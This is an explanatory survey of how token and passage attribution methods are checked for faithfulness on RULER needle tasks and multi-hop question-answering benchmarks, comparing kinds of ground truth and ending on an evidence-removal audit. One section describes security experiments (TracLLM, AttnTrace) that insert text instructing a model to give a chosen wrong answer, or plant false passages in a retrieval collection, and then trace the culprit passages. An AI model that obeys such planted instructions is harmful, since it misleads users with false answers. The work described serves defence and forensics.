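# Testing whether explanations are faithful on long-context retrieval and multi-hop question answering

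## Faithfulness, attribution methods and the benchmarks

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token's probability from all the text before it. Its input, the prompt, may be a single question or a question with several hundred pages of documents attached. An attribution method scores each part of the input, such as a token, sentence or passage, by how much it contributed to a particular output. Engineers use these scores to find the passage behind a wrong answer or to trim a prompt to what the model needs, and readers may use them to decide whether to trust an answer.

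The scores are hard to verify because nobody has a record of which sentences actually produced an answer. To address this, researchers have used tasks where they believe they know which part of the prompt holds the evidence. In some, they insert a fact into a long, unrelated text and ask the model to retrieve it. Others are multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts in steps, or hops.

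### Correct, supported, used

MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, contains the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" One passage in the prompt identifies Sam Nujoma as the first president, another reports that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him, and the remaining passages are distractors. Suppose a model answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba" and cites the two relevant passages. The answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. The passages support it if a reader could work out the answer from them alone, regardless of what any model does with them. Neither condition shows that the model used the passages. Namibia's presidents appear in plenty of training text, so the model could have produced the name from memory without using the passages. In that case, the answer would be correct and fully supported, but an explanation that attributes it to the two passages would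 be wrong.

In practice, too, a system can answer correctly without citing all the supporting evidence. Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026), in *Toryx Stratum*, tested a commercial question-answering system on 300 MuSiQue questions. Its answer matched the reference exactly on 55.0% of them. On 43.7%, it both matched the reference and cited all the gold evidence, meaning the passages that a benchmark's makers mark as supporting the answer. So on roughly one question in nine, the system got the answer right with an incomplete citation. The evaluation did not test whether each cited passage entails the step it accompanies, and neither percentage measures what the model used to produce its answer.

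Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its output will read well, but nothing connects it to the computation behind the prediction. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, may believe the explanation gives the model's actual reasons and act on it.

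They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. Their example is an imaginary heat map (a display that colors words by their scores) that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would do better with this heat map than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would be random.

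Jacovi and Goldberg draw some strict rules from this. Faithfulness tests should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge whether it matches the model's computation would already understand the model and need no explanation. The tests should not use human-provided gold labels either, because an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and labels bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to have done. Taken literally, this second rule forbids scoring attributions against a benchmark's gold evidence, which is common in research on these tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a determined critic will always find a counterexample, because any explanation approximates the computation and loses something. They would therefore rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input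 than declare a method faithful or not.

### Families of attribution method

An attribution method takes an input divided into parts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and a target span *y*, which is the stretch of output being explained, and returns one score for each part. Families of methods differ in how they compute the scores.

Perturbation methods delete or mask one part of the input, run the model again, and score that part by how much the probability of *y* falls. The score reflects a real effect on the model, but one measured on an incomplete prompt. Each part needs one extra run, which is manageable for twenty passages but impractical for a hundred thousand tokens.

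Gradient methods use calculus instead of deleting tokens. They compute the gradient, which measures how fast the probability of *y* would change if a token's numerical representation changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a widely used variant, adds up these gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that classic methods of this type can take more than ten hours to explain a single 5,000-token output.

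Relevance propagation works backward from the output through the network, dividing the credit at each layer among the components that fed into it, until all the credit is assigned to input tokens. AttnLRP is one such method, and Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace is similar. They describe FlashTrace's score as the amount of a token's representation that reaches the target span. They distinguish this from a direct causal effect and compare it with perturbation results.

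Attention-based methods take their scores from attention weights, which determine how much information from each earlier token a layer of the network mixes into the current one. Some methods combine these weights with gradients. Obtaining the weights takes almost no extra computation. Some researchers treated them as explanations in themselves, but by 2020 several critical studies had cast doubt on this view, according to Jacovi and Goldberg.

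To build a learned surrogate, the researcher also deletes text, but removes many random subsets of the parts and records the probability of *y* each time. The researcher then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, that predicts this probability from which parts were present, and uses its coefficients as the scores.

Giving each part of the input a single score relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They describe the assumption as commonly used but do not endorse it. The Namibia question fits this assumption poorly, because the passage about Nujoma's successor is of little use to a model unless it gets Nujoma's name from somewhere else.

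Perturbation and surrogate methods need only the model's output probabilities, while the other families need its internal values, so much of this research uses models whose weights anyone can download. Pan and colleagues, for instance, ran their preliminary experiments on Qwen-3 8B, which is small by current standards.

### RULER

In 2023 Gregory Kamradt published a long-context test that hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that the sentence answers. Models soon scored close to perfect on it. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) responded with *RULER*, a program that generates harder variants at whatever length the user sets. Its standard suite has thirteen tasks: eight needle tasks, one variable-tracking task, two that involve finding the most frequent words in a list, and two ordinary question-answering tasks with padding.

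A RULER needle is a sentence that pairs a key with a value. The program picks both and inserts the sentence into a haystack of filler long enough to reach the target length. The filler is either a few stock sentences repeated many times or essays by the programmer Paul Graham. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), which reuses the code, describes the needle's position as random. It also reports that the code measures length with one fixed tokenizer and counts the space reserved for the answer. A "64K" prompt may therefore be longer or shorter for a model with a different tokenizer.

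A multi-key prompt, cut down to its skeleton, looks like this:

> Some special magic numbers are hidden within the following text. […] One of the special magic numbers for harbour is: 4810273. […] One of the special magic numbers for violin is: 7725916. […] What is the special magic number for violin mentioned in the provided text?

The correct output is 7725916. The sentence about the harbour is a distractor, meaning any text in the prompt that is not part of the gold evidence. It is a difficult one because it has the same form as the needle. The easiest multi-key task has four such sentences among the essays. The two harder ones fill the whole haystack with needles instead of essays, and the hardest uses 32-digit random identifiers for both keys and values. A multi-value task gives four needles the same key and asks for all four values. A multi-query task asks for the values of four different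 keys at once. Gold evidence is therefore one sentence in some needle tasks and four in others, which affects any calculation of the share of it that an attribution found.

Hsieh and colleagues end each prompt with the opening words of the answer, stopping just before the number, to keep models from refusing or explaining. They check only whether the right string appears in the output. This setup is convenient for attribution because the target span can be the number alone.

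Variable tracking replaces the single needle with a chain:

> […] VAR QXT = 58213 […] VAR LMB = QXT […] VAR RWE = LMB […] Find all variables that are assigned the value 58213 in the text above.

The answer is QXT, LMB and RWE, but only QXT appears next to the number. In the standard setting, the chain has four links after the first assignment, so the model must return five names. The user can add links to the chain or add other chains that lead to different numbers. Every prompt also includes a solved example before the real problem, so it contains a second set of assignments that looks like evidence but isn't evidence for the real problem.

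For padded question answering, the program takes a question from SQuAD, where one paragraph is enough to answer it, or from HotpotQA, where several facts are needed. It then mixes the paragraphs that contain the answer with randomly chosen paragraphs from the same dataset. The question serves as the key, but it no longer matches the needle word for word. The word-frequency tasks are of little use for checking attributions against known evidence because their evidence is spread over a large part of the prompt.

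### MuSiQue

RULER's chains are artificial, whereas *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses chains of real facts, designed so that a model cannot skip a step. It builds them from existing single-step questions, each with its own Wikipedia paragraph. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that the second mentions, the answer to the second does not occur in the first question, and the two paragraphs differ. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" can be joined to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Repeating this step gives questions of two, three and four hops in six shapes, some of them straight chains and some with branches that meet. One four-hop question requires identifying the woman who introduced the Louis XVI style at court (Marie Antoinette), her mother (Maria Theresa), the city where her mother died (Vienna) and the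 year Napoleon occupied it (1805). Crowd workers wrote the final wording of the questions.

A model can sometimes answer a question built from several simpler ones without working through each of them. Trivedi and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA that asks for the famous satirical novel by whoever wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model need not work out that this is Kurt Vonnegut, because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. Trivedi and colleagues also compare the chances of success with and without the earlier steps. If a model answers each step correctly with probability *p*, it gets through all *k* steps with probability at most *p*ᵏ. If it can guess the last answer without the earlier ones, it succeeds with some probability *r* that doesn't depend on the number of steps. At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 4, working through the steps succeeds at most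 about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time does better.

The filter against this has two conditions, which a strong reading model *M* serves to test:

- *M* should fail on a later question once the earlier answer it depends on has been masked out ("Who succeeded [blank]?"), even with the paragraphs in front of it.
- *M* should fail on each single-step question when it has no paragraphs at all.

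In practice, *M* was a pair of Longformer models, a type of network from 2020. In the masked test, the models received the right paragraph along with nine distractors. A question passed only if the predicted answers overlapped little with the true one, or if they overlapped partly and the models did not reliably identify the right paragraph. Of the later questions, 26.5% passed. The no-paragraph test was less strict, and 74.5% of the opening questions passed it.

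Only opening questions had to pass the no-paragraph test. A later question such as "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" was never tested this way with the name left in, and a model that has memorized more facts than a 2020 Longformer may be able to answer it without the paragraph. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether current models need the gold paragraphs.

Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs, of which two to four are gold, one per hop. The distractors come from the same pool as the gold paragraphs, so that style and subject don't reveal which paragraphs are gold. They were retrieved using the single-step questions with the intermediate answers deleted. The dataset has 24,814 questions. About two thirds have two hops and only 8% have four, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects short chains. A second version pairs every question with a near-identical prompt in which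 one step can no longer be answered.

### HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MoreHopQA

Explanation researchers also use three neighbors of MuSiQue that differ from it mainly in who decided what counts as evidence.

In *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers saw two Wikipedia paragraphs, typically joined by a hyperlink, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences they had relied on. These sentence-level labels, called supporting facts, are finer than MuSiQue's paragraph labels. The process didn't include masking one hop to check whether the other was enough to answer the question, which led to the Vonnegut problem.

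*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset built from templates and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as subject, relation, object triples. For example, a program combines "John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter – father – the 6th Earl" and "the 6th Earl – father – the 5th Earl" into a question about the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather, and keeps the two triples as a written-out reasoning path.

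In all of these datasets, most answers can be copied from a paragraph. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) removes that possibility by adding a step of arithmetic, common sense or symbolic reasoning to two-hop questions from the three older sets. For example, the answer to "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" is 27 September 1601, which appears in the paragraph on Louis XIII. The new question asks for the date three weeks later, 18 October 1601, which doesn't appear in any paragraph. A method that only finds where the answer occurs in the prompt will therefore identify some of the gold evidence on HotpotQA, but on MoreHopQA it has no answer string to locate.

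| Dataset | Source of the questions | Hops | Paragraphs per question | Gold paragraphs | Finest evidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | crowd workers | 2 | 10 | 2 | sentence |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | templates and Wikidata | 2 or 4 | 10 | 2 or 4 | sentence, fact triple |
| MuSiQue | joined single-step questions | 2 to 4 | 20 | 2 to 4 | paragraph |
| MoreHopQA | older two-hop questions, extended | 2, plus at least one added step | varies with setup | 2 | sub-questions and their answers |

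MoreHopQA is also much the smallest, with 1,118 questions that people have verified.

### How current models score

Many evaluators explain only correct answers, so accuracy limits how much of a benchmark they can use. On RULER, accuracy depends mostly on prompt length and the task. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues measured an average of 96.6% for GPT-4 at 4,000 tokens and 81.2% at 128,000. By October 2026, the lengths of interest had increased. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) tested two recent open-weight models at lengths far beyond those their makers advertise. Qwen-3.8-27B with its ordinary attention still averaged 59.9% at ten million tokens. The two harder multi-key tasks were among those where accuracy fell the most.

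Attribution studies usually use shorter prompts and smaller models. In that range, *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026) gives October 2026 figures of 96.5% for Qwen3-8B at 4,000 tokens and 87.8% at 32,000, and 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B at 64,000. The 32,000- and 64,000-token tests used only 15 to 25 questions per task. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports a much steeper decline, from 96.6% at 8,000 tokens to 46.9% at 131,000, for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano adapted to Indian languages.

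An average over thirteen tasks hides how much they differ in difficulty. In *Merlin* (May 2026), a Gemini model answered all 50 items correctly on the hardest multi-key task at both 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. A Claude model scored 76% and 74% on padded HotpotQA at those lengths.

The best recent comparison on the multi-hop sets is by Sánchez and colleagues, who tested eleven models on MuSiQue on October 5, 2026, and then tested the top five on the other two benchmarks. The figures are percentages of answers that exactly match the reference, on 300 questions each.

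| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.7 | 82.7 | 67.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.7 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.0 | 82.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-6.1 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 58.0 |

These conditions are harder than the original ones because the prompts held about 45 passages per MuSiQue question instead of 20, and about 35 instead of 10 for the other two. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. On F1, which gives credit for partial overlap with the reference, the same five models score 74.5 to 78.6 on MuSiQue. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues measured a human F1 of 78.0 on a sample of 125 questions. The models are now roughly level with the human annotators, although differences in samples and prompts make the comparison approximate.

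Distractors account for part of the remaining errors. Sánchez and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-parameter model on 200 MuSiQue development questions, and it scored 68.0% with only the gold passages, against 52.5% with all the passages. Even with only the gold passages, almost a third of its answers were not exact matches. An evaluator who restricts the test to exactly matched answers would discard all of these questions, and would discard a larger share of the long chains if those are harder.

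### Borrowed for a different purpose

Explanation researchers use these tasks because the location of the evidence is known before any model runs. RULER's program inserts the needle, so its position is known to the token. MuSiQue's gold paragraphs come from the questions that were combined into each chain, and HotpotQA's crowd workers marked the evidence. An evaluator can therefore score thousands of attributions without human judgments of each one. Pan and colleagues measure recovery rate on RULER, which is the share of known evidence tokens that rank in the top 10% of input tokens by attribution score. They also use HotpotQA and MoreHopQA.

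However, none of the benchmarks' makers set out to test attribution methods. Hsieh and colleagues offer RULER as a convenient check on the behavior of long-context models and advise against preferring it to more realistic tests. Trivedi and colleagues wanted questions that would expose models that skip steps. HotpotQA comes closest to that purpose. Yang and colleagues wrote that comparing a model's predicted supporting facts with the marked ones tests its explainability, and *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes the marked sentences as explanations. But these predictions are an extra output that the model learns to produce from the workers' marks. They show that it can name the sentences people chose, though it may still have found the answer some other way.

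Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to pick out the supporting paragraphs without showing it the question. Its F1 was 0.0 on MuSiQue, 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a list of paragraphs can therefore match nearly all of the gold evidence without depending on the question, let alone on how a model answered it.

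## Choosing a ground truth for the explanation

To score an attribution, an evaluator needs a list of the parts of the prompt that mattered for the answer. The list can come from the test's design, human readers, an experiment on the model, or other language models. Each source yields a percentage, but the percentages mean different things, because someone who calls a passage "the evidence" for an answer may be making any of four claims.

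### Four claims about a passage

Suppose a model reads a question and a long text, and gives an answer. The claims about one passage in that text are:

- Design: somebody wrote, inserted or marked the passage as the place where a reader should find the answer.
- Sufficiency: the model gives the same answer when the prompt holds only the question and this passage.
- Necessity: the model stops giving the answer when the evaluator removes this passage and leaves everything else in place.
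- Use: in the original run, with the full text, the computation that produced the answer drew on this passage.

Design is a property of the benchmark, so it is the same for every model. Sufficiency and necessity depend on a model's behavior, and checking either one usually takes at least one more run. A faithful explanation has to report what the model used, and changing the input gives only indirect evidence of that.

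Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the example of a question about whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Both texts are necessary, and neither is sufficient alone. If a prompt instead contains the same fact twice, either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary, and the model may have used one or both. A passage on Namibia's second president may only have reinforced an answer that the model already had from memory, in which case the model used the passage without needing it.

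Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, build this last distinction into their labels. When a model gives the answer that a piece of supplied information points to, they withhold the information and draw four fresh samples. They label the information influential if the same answer appears in at most one sample and non-influential if it appears in three or four, and they leave the case unscored if it appears in exactly two. They say the labels measure dependence rather than internal reliance, since information that reinforces an answer the model would give anyway counts as non-influential. They also distinguish dependence from evidential support, on which a model can do well by citing everything relevant, including passages that made no difference to its answer.

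### Needles and assignment chains

RULER is designed so that a model needs the needle to answer, and a correct answer shows, without another run, that the model did need it and used it. The program draws each seven-digit value at random, so a model has roughly one chance in nine million of guessing it. If the model outputs 7725916, and that number occurs once in the prompt, it must have come from the needle.

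That argument applies only to the digits in the sentence. In the easiest task, which hides a single magic number among essays, a model could copy the only seven-digit number it finds and ignore the key. The word "violin" may therefore not have mattered, but an evaluator who treats the whole sentence as gold evidence will still expect it to score high.

The argument also fails for wrong answers. When Hsieh and colleagues filled the entire haystack with needles, Yi-34B, an open model of the time, often returned a value located near the right one. A faithful explanation of that output would point to the neighboring needle, but an evaluator who scores against the designed needle would mark the explanation wrong.

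For variable tracking, the usual gold evidence is the chain. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which presents an attribution method for reasoning models, treats the assignment statements along the target chain as the evidence. A reader who works from the number to the last variable needs every one of these statements, but a model may not. In the standard setting, the problem contains only one chain, so a model could answer correctly by listing every variable name it sees, without following the links. Adding chains that lead to other numbers prevents this shortcut.

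The full chain is also a better ground truth for some target spans than for others. In the example with QXT, LMB and RWE, the first assignment is enough to show that QXT belongs in the answer, while RWE depends on all three statements. An evaluator who explains one name at a time therefore needs a different gold set for each name.

Sometimes a model's output comes from text that the benchmark doesn't list as evidence. On one of RULER's word-frequency tasks at 128,000 tokens, Hsieh and colleagues found that more than 80% of Yi-34B's output was a string copied from the solved example at the start of the prompt. They saw the same copying on variable tracking. The correct explanation for such an output is the solved example, which no gold set includes.

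### Passages that people marked

Gold paragraphs and sentences are enough for a reader to work out the answer, but they may not be enough for a given model. Sánchez and colleagues' model made errors when it was given only the gold passages.

The marks are even weaker evidence that the model used the marked paragraphs. As Hsieh and colleagues added distracting paragraphs to the question-answering tasks, Yi-34B's accuracy fell toward its accuracy without any documents, and some of its answers matched the ones it gave without documents. When such an answer is correct, the gold paragraph supports it, but the model may not have used that paragraph to reach it.

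Gold-passage labels remain attractive because, unlike needles, they cover ordinary prose and questions that need several facts. But a low score against them may mean either that the attribution method missed what the model relied on or that it correctly showed the model skipping a hop. An evaluator can't tell which from the annotation alone, and has to remove gold passages and measure how often the correct answer disappears, which is the behavioral necessity rate.

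### Text that changed the answer

An evaluator can insert text that makes the model give an answer it would not otherwise give, and then test whether each method finds the inserted text. This avoids having to ask people what ought to matter. TracLLM and its successor AttnTrace both use this design. Both come from security research, where the practical task is to find which part of a document misled a model.

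Wang and colleagues took 100 long documents, each with its own question, from each of three datasets, MuSiQue, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and QMSum (questions about meeting transcripts). Average document length ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words across the datasets. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote an incorrect answer. At five random places in the document, the researchers inserted a short text directing the model to give that answer. They cut the document into 100-word passages and counted a passage as ground truth if it overlapped with the inserted text. Each method returned its five highest-scored passages. Precision is the share of those five that are ground truth, and recall is the share of all ground-truth passages that appear among the five.

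TracLLM divides the passages into groups, scores each group by its effect on the probability of the output, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them and repeats until single passages remain. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reused the data. It takes the attention weights from the few most-attended tokens in each passage and averages them over 30 random subsets of the passages. Both teams explained the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, and three of the four TracLLM researchers also worked on AttnTrace. The figures are precision and recall.

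| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.78 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.77 |
| Each passage scored alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.77 |
| Learned surrogate (ContextCite) | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.70 |
| Plain averaged attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.15 |
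| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.06 |

The recall figures understate performance. Some insertions straddle two passages, and the ratio of precision to recall implies about six ground-truth passages per MuSiQue prompt, so a list of five cannot reach a recall much above 0.8. Recall also depends on the size of the pieces. In another TracLLM test, it was 0.54 when the researchers cut the text into sentences and 0.99 when they cut it into paragraphs. Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, does badly here largely because four other copies of the inserted text remain.

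This ground truth is stronger than an annotation because it rests on a comparison. Without the inserted text, the chosen incorrect answers never appeared in the outputs on any of the three datasets. With three copies inserted, they appeared in 77% of outputs on MuSiQue, 96% on NarrativeQA and 88% on QMSum. The two sets of prompts differ only in the insertion, so the insertion caused the change. After the researchers removed the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest, the rates fell to 3%, 2% and 0%. An annotator's mark, by contrast, would be the same whether the model read the passage or ignored the whole prompt. The experiment also avoids part of the problem Jacovi and Goldberg raise about gold labels, since the output to be explained is wrong and the ground truth doesn't depend on anyone's view of what the model should have done.

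Planted text is a less reliable ground truth when the model sometimes gives the target answer without it. In a second experiment, on HotpotQA and two other datasets, Wang and colleagues planted passages containing false answers in the collection that a search system draws on. On HotpotQA, the target answer appeared in 17% of outputs without planted text and 68% with it. Up to a quarter of the apparent successes might therefore have occurred anyway, and for those the planted passages would be the wrong ground truth. In a version of the test with five planted passages per question, TracLLM's precision and recall on this dataset were both 0.80, and AttnTrace's were both 0.95.

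Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that a method can score well on this design without using the model being explained. They tried a baseline that measures how similar each passage is to the output, using a separate embedding model (one that turns text into numerical vectors). On MuSiQue, it reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, about the same as ContextCite. The inserted text contains the wrong answer, so a method that selects text resembling the output will often select it. However, the researchers also tried ten cases in which the incorrect answer differed from the correct one by a single word, and TracLLM still had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.69.

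The second result concerns closed models, whose attention weights outsiders can't see. Wang and colleagues computed AttnTrace's scores on Llama-3.1-8B and used them to explain outputs from GPT-5 and other models. With three insertions per MuSiQue document, precision on GPT-5's outputs was 0.68 and recall 0.92, almost the same as on Llama's own. This is useful to someone investigating an attack, but it is odd evidence of faithfulness because the scores describe the attention of a model that didn't write the answer.

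An inserted text that works on its own is also very different from the evidence for a multi-hop question. The TracLLM experiments include a closer analogue, in which one inserted text holds the content, another directs the model to it, and the answer changes only when both are present. In the prompt-based version, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, scoring each passage alone found 14% of the inserted passages and TracLLM found 95%, although the two methods had performed equally well on the five-copy test. A ranking of methods based on repeated, self-sufficient insertions may therefore be a poor predictor of how they perform on chains.

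The same procedure works with harmless text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent 100 questions with matching statements that involve no common knowledge, and inserted each statement in three places. Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of the questions correctly, and none after the researchers removed the five passages TracLLM ranked highest. This is probably the better design for an evaluator who is more interested in evidence than in attacks, because the evidence is planted and its effect on the answer is measured.

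### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use a different experiment to find out where an answer came from. They first ask the model a question with no supporting text and record its answer from memory, then supply a passage that leads to a different answer. For example, a model answers "Newport" from memory when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. If it answers "Ankara" after reading a false passage that puts the club in Ankara, the answer came from the passage.

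They use four context conditions:

- Conflicting: one passage that contradicts the model's memory.
- Irrelevant: one passage about something else, which contains a tempting wrong answer.
- Double-conflicting: two passages that contradict memory and each other.
- Mixed: one irrelevant passage and one conflicting passage.

They also swap the order of the two passages to separate the effect of position from that of content. They then sort the items by the answer the model gave, so that the ground truth follows the model's behavior on each item. A good explanation should rank the passage's tokens higher when the answer came from the passage than when it came from memory. When there are two passages, it should rank tokens from the one the model used above tokens from the other.

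Sun and colleagues compared four explanation methods on questions from four datasets of simple facts. They used five small, mostly old models: GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. Three of the methods are standard ones, namely integrated gradients, attention weights and feature ablation, which replaces one token at a time with padding. The fourth, their own MechLight, selects the attention head (one of many parallel attention units in each layer) that most favors the answer given over its rival, and uses that head's weights as scores.

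MechLight did best overall, followed by feature ablation, whose results varied widely between models and datasets. None of the methods did well in absolute terms. One measure is how much an observer's uncertainty about the answer's source falls after seeing the top five scores. With a single conflicting passage, feature ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty in half of the combinations of model and dataset, and MechLight removed about 16.5%. Integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed about 25%.

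All four methods became less accurate on longer passages, though even these were only about a page long. They also had position biases that remained after the swap. On the longer texts, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favor the passage nearer the question, while the two attention-based methods favored the earlier one. How well attention performed also depended on the test. For Qwen2.5-7B with one conflicting passage, it scored best of the four on a measure that masks the top-ranked tokens, but it was nearly useless for telling whether the model had used the passage or its memory.

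MechLight leads the other three methods, but it also uses more information. Choosing its attention head requires both candidate answers and a record of which of them matched the passage or memory, while the other methods are given only the answer itself.

The ground truth is also uncertain for answers from memory. Sun and colleagues drop passages that reveal the model's remembered answer, but in their own illustration the false passage describes the club as based in Newport, and the question also contains the word. A model that answers "Newport" may be remembering or copying, while "Ankara" is much safer evidence of where the answer came from. Sun and colleagues also note that every item has one dominant source, so the framework doesn't yet cover answers that combine passages, and they name multi-hop questions as an extension.

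### Labels from other language models

Experiments like these require running a model and changing its input in a controlled way. It is simpler to ask another language model to mark the evidence, as Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did for 2,000 items in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Each item contains part of a story from NarrativeQA, then a short science passage from the SciQ dataset, then a question about the science. In their example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence explains that photosynthesis takes place mainly in the leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place.

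GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the answer and the smallest set of supporting cues in the science passage, and Pramanik and colleagues kept only the tokens that both had marked. The two models agreed closely, with an F1 of 0.91 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects for chance agreement). The main score is the total attribution on the kept tokens minus the attribution on the story. HETA scored highest on all four models tested, from 4.25 to 5.10, and ReAgent came second, from 3.35 to 3.78.

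The agreement between the two labelers shows that they read the passage alike, but not how GPT-J, Llama or the other models being explained reached their answers, because neither labeler observed those models. The labels mark which words support the answer, as a human annotator's would, so a high score may reflect plausibility more than faithfulness. Taking the intersection removes each labeler's idiosyncrasies but leaves any assumptions they share, and two models from the same company may share many. The photosynthesis question has the same weakness as the Namibia one. A model of any size probably knows the answer without the passage, so an explanation that credits the passage could match the labels and still be wrong.

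The science passage always comes second, next to the question, so a method biased toward late text would score higher regardless of what the model did. The reporting is also inconsistent. The results caption calls the labels "human-annotated", but according to the dataset description, language models produced them. The formula scales the attributions to sum to one, which limits the score to between −1 and 1, so the reported values near 5 must be on another scale.

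### Locations without weights

Each ground truth so far identifies places in the prompt but doesn't give the correct score for each place. For instance, *DeltaTrace* reports recall on RULER using the same top-10% cutoff as Pan and colleagues' recovery rate. Two methods can have the same recall even if one puts nine tenths of its total score on the needle and the other puts one tenth there, as long as the needle's tokens fall within the cutoff for both.

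Better annotation wouldn't fix this, because the correct weight depends on how the evaluator intends to change the prompt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful relative to a model, a chosen family of interventions and a tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. The model's training must also have covered inputs altered in this way, since otherwise the effects may reflect how unfamiliar the altered prompt is.

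When a prompt states the answer in two places and the model answers correctly whenever it sees at least one copy, the right weights depend on how credit is assigned. Removing one copy at a time gives each copy a weight of 0, showing the model each copy alone gives each a weight of 1, and dividing the credit equally gives each ½. All three describe the model correctly, and all three are compatible with a benchmark that marks both copies as gold evidence. The same problem arises within a single needle, where there is no general way to say how much of the credit belongs to the key and how much to the digits.

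The table therefore covers only locations. "Untested" means that the ground truth cannot settle the claim without a further experiment on the model.

| Ground truth | Designed to be relevant | Sufficient | Necessary | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle with a random value | yes | untested | yes, if the answer is correct and the value occurs once | yes, for the value itself |
| Assignment chain | yes | untested | untested for each link | untested for each link |
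| Passages marked by people | yes | for a reader | untested | untested |
| Inserted text that changed the answer | yes | yes, given the rest of the prompt | yes, for all copies together | yes, for the copies as a group |
| Passage that contradicts memory | yes | yes, if the model gives the passage's answer | yes, on the same condition | yes, for the passage as a whole |
| Evidence marked by language models | yes | in the labelers' judgment | untested | untested |

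## Checking that the model depends on the gold evidence

An evaluator can test whether a model needs the passages that people have marked as evidence by removing them. This takes a few extra runs per question and no attribution method. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five multi-hop benchmarks. On each benchmark, current models kept on average more than half of their correct answers when a piece of evidence that the benchmark treats as necessary was removed.

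### The audit step by step

The evaluator asks the same model the same question under four conditions:

1. Full text: the prompt holds all the gold passages and all the distractors.
2. One gold item removed: everything else stays in place. The evaluator repeats this for each gold item in turn.
3. Background removed: the evaluator deletes a similar amount of distractor text and leaves the gold evidence alone.
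4. No text: the model sees only the question.

The third condition is a control that removes a distractor of the same length as the gold passage. Models sometimes change their answers when any text is removed, so a wrong answer after removing the gold passage is weak evidence that the model depends on it, unless the model still answers correctly without the distractor.

Tao and colleagues ran the first three conditions. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for AI agents, uses a version of the fourth. The researchers gave three models each of the benchmark's 1,604 questions without documents, told them to abstain when unsure, and flagged a question as guessable if at least two answered it correctly. Because the flag depends on those three models, a different model may still answer some unflagged questions correctly without the documents.

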